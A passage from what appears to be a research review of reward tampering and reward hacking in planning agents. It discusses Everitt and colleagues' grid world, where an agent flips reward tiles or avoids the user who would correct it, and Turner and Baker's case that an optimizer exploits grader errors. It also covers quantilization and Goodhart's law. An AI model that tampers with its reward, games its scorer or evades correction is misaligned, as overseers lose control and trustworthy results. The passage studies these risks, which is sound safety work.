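Planning with a learned reward also matters for proposals to prevent reward tampering, in which an agent raises its reward by interfering with whatever computes it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a small grid world where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. Visiting the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also step on two other tiles, one that switches the reward for rocks between −1 and +1 and one that does the same for diamonds. An agent that maximizes the reward it will receive sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything.

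One solution, which they credit to Schmidhuber (2007), is called current-RF optimization, where RF stands for reward function. At time $k$, the agent simulates future states and scores all of them with the reward function it has now. With $\Theta_t$ as the reward function's parameters at time $t$, the objective changes as follows:

$$\text{standard agent:}\;\; \min \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} \ell(s_t;\Theta_t) \qquad\qquad \text{current-RF agent:}\;\; \min \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} \ell(s_t;\Theta_k)$$

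A later change to the parameters no longer lowers the sum directly. How the agent treats the user depends on how it expects to act later. If it expects to follow whatever reward function is in force at the time, it has a reason to protect the current one, and in the grid world it avoids the user and gathers rocks. If it plans as though it would control all its future actions, it neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles, and it ends up gathering diamonds. The proof that tampering serves no purpose for this second agent assumes that the reward function cannot directly affect the world and that each reward depends only on the state. The proof for the first agent also assumes that the reward function carries no information about how the world will develop.

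When the agent learns both the dynamics and the reward, the simulated states are the world model's predictions and $\Theta_k$ is the cost network's weights. The objective is then the two-network cost above, and the search can exploit errors in either network. An agent that evaluates predicted futures can prefer a plan because of a world-model error and discover the error only by acting, whereas an agent that learns only from rewards received in real states gets no reward from such errors. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that pushing a diamond into a corner leaves one diamond there and a second one in the goal area. The agent that plans with this model will plan to push diamonds into corners, even if its reward function counts diamonds perfectly and it never goes near the tiles.

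This doesn't contradict Everitt and colleagues, who exclude the "gaming" of a reward function from their definition of tampering. They describe their design principles as robust to tampering however capable the agent becomes. That robustness doesn't extend to errors in the networks, which a better optimizer is usually better at finding.

When an agent has no reason to avoid the user, people can more easily correct its reward function after a bad plan. Each correction works like a round of retraining a reward model, with the diminishing gains found for language models, and it doesn't fix the world model's errors. Everitt and colleagues also discuss agents that treat the intended reward function as unknown and infer it from what users tell them. This inference is highly sensitive to the agent's prior beliefs and to the assumed link between the users' data and their wishes, which the designers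 have to specify. A search could exploit errors in these assumptions as well.

### Whether to optimize a scorer at all

Turner and Baker (2022) argue in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* that the agent's design causes the problem. They consider an AI system in which an actor proposes plans, a grader rates them, and the actor is motivated only to get high ratings. Such an actor searches for inputs on which the grader errs. It can do this without tampering with the grader, which can be a function inside the agent that predicts, say, how many diamonds a plan will produce. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, so Turner and Baker expect that a strong enough search will always find some plan that the grader overrates. They doubt that anyone can build a grader that is robust to such a search, even for a goal as simple as making diamonds.

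The essay compares two children. One cares about how his mother rates his behaviour, and the other cares about working hard. The two behave alike while they are young. As the first grows cleverer, he finds ever stranger ways to get a high rating from his mental model of his mother, while the second has no reason to look for them. The essay advises building agents of the second kind. It doesn't object to an agent that thinks of five plans and picks the one it rates best, because the rating isn't the only thing that drives the agent's search. A gradient planner with a learned reward closely resembles the agents the essay does object to, since it changes the plan only to improve the score.

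In the discussion of the essay, Wei Dai objected that an AI system that doesn't search hard for the best plan would lose to a competitor that does. Turner answered that searching over all plans wastes effort, because the agent must also defend its own evaluation against the search, and that people usually consider only a few plans that their habits of thought suggest. Dai replied that choosing among a few plans is still a search for the highest-rated one, and that people still fall for bad ideas. He pointed out that funding organizations receive many proposals designed to impress them, and respond by making their evaluation harder to fool.

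The planning experiments support parts of both positions. CEM lost working plans on Wall, which supports Turner and Baker's basic mechanism, and learned proposals succeeded on AntMaze, which supports limiting the search. But limits can leave bad plans inside the permitted set, as Dai warned and as clipping the actions on Cube showed. Making the scorer harder to exploit also worked, since the round-trip check preserved most of the working plans on Wall, though less reliably in longer searches.

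Other commenters proposed changes to the scorer or the search that the experiments also touch on:

- **Several graders.** One commenter suggested looking for plans on which many differently trained graders agree. Turner objected that the actor would still be trying to fool each of them. In the planning experiments on Wall, an ensemble of world models helped less than the round-trip check.
- **A soft maximum.** Another argued that picking the single best plan selects for noise, and that a planner which weights plans by their ratings avoids this. MPPI does just that, and its adversarial rate on Wall was higher than CEM's with both models tested.
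- **A generative prior.** Charles Foster compared human planning to a model that generates plausible plans and lets a classifier's gradient nudge them towards success. Diffuser works this way. Searching for the plan with the best combination of plausibility and rating is different, because the single most probable outcome can be very unusual. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, though a typical one has about 40 tails.

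One way to use a prior is quantilization, in which the agent picks at random from, say, the best-rated tenth of a trusted distribution of plans. This makes no plan more than ten times as likely as it was in that distribution. If one plan in 10,000 fools the grader, the agent picks such a plan at most 0.1% of the time. Picking the best-rated of 9,000 samples would select one 59% of the time if such plans always get the top rating. CEM also keeps the best tenth, but it repeatedly samples around them, so the factor of ten compounds with every round. A commenter noted that quantilization gives up some capability for safety and still needs a trusted distribution to start from. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* proposes setting the fraction according to how reliably the agent represents its goal.

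How much search is safe depends on how the scorer's errors are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart’s law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that optimizing a measure can become counterproductive when its discrepancy from the goal has a long-tailed distribution, meaning that large discrepancies are common enough. Suppose true costs vary between plans with a standard deviation of 1, and the scorer's errors are independent of them. If the errors are normal with the same standard deviation, the true cost of the best-rated plan is about 2.0 better than average among 300 plans and about 3.4 better among a million, so more search keeps helping. Suppose instead that the chance of underestimating a plan's cost by more than $x$ is $1/x^2$. The largest underestimate is then typically about 4 among 10 plans, 20 among 300 and 1,200 among a million. It soon becomes much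 larger than the real differences between plans, and the search picks a plan that is about average.

Planning experiments provide little evidence about the strongest form of Turner and Baker's argument, which concerns agents that understand how their grader works and plans rich enough to manipulate a human rater. The planners tested so far adjust at most several thousand numbers to lower a score. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* cites a theorem that lends the argument some support: if "unhackable" means that raising one reward never lowers the other, two different reward functions are unhackable over all possible policies only if one of them is constant. But a planner that searches a restricted set needs its scorer to be accurate only on that set, and CEM with DINO-WM lost none of the problems it had solved on Push-T or PointMaze. None of the planning experiments includes an agent that cares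 about diamonds directly, so they can't show whether that design would avoid the problem.
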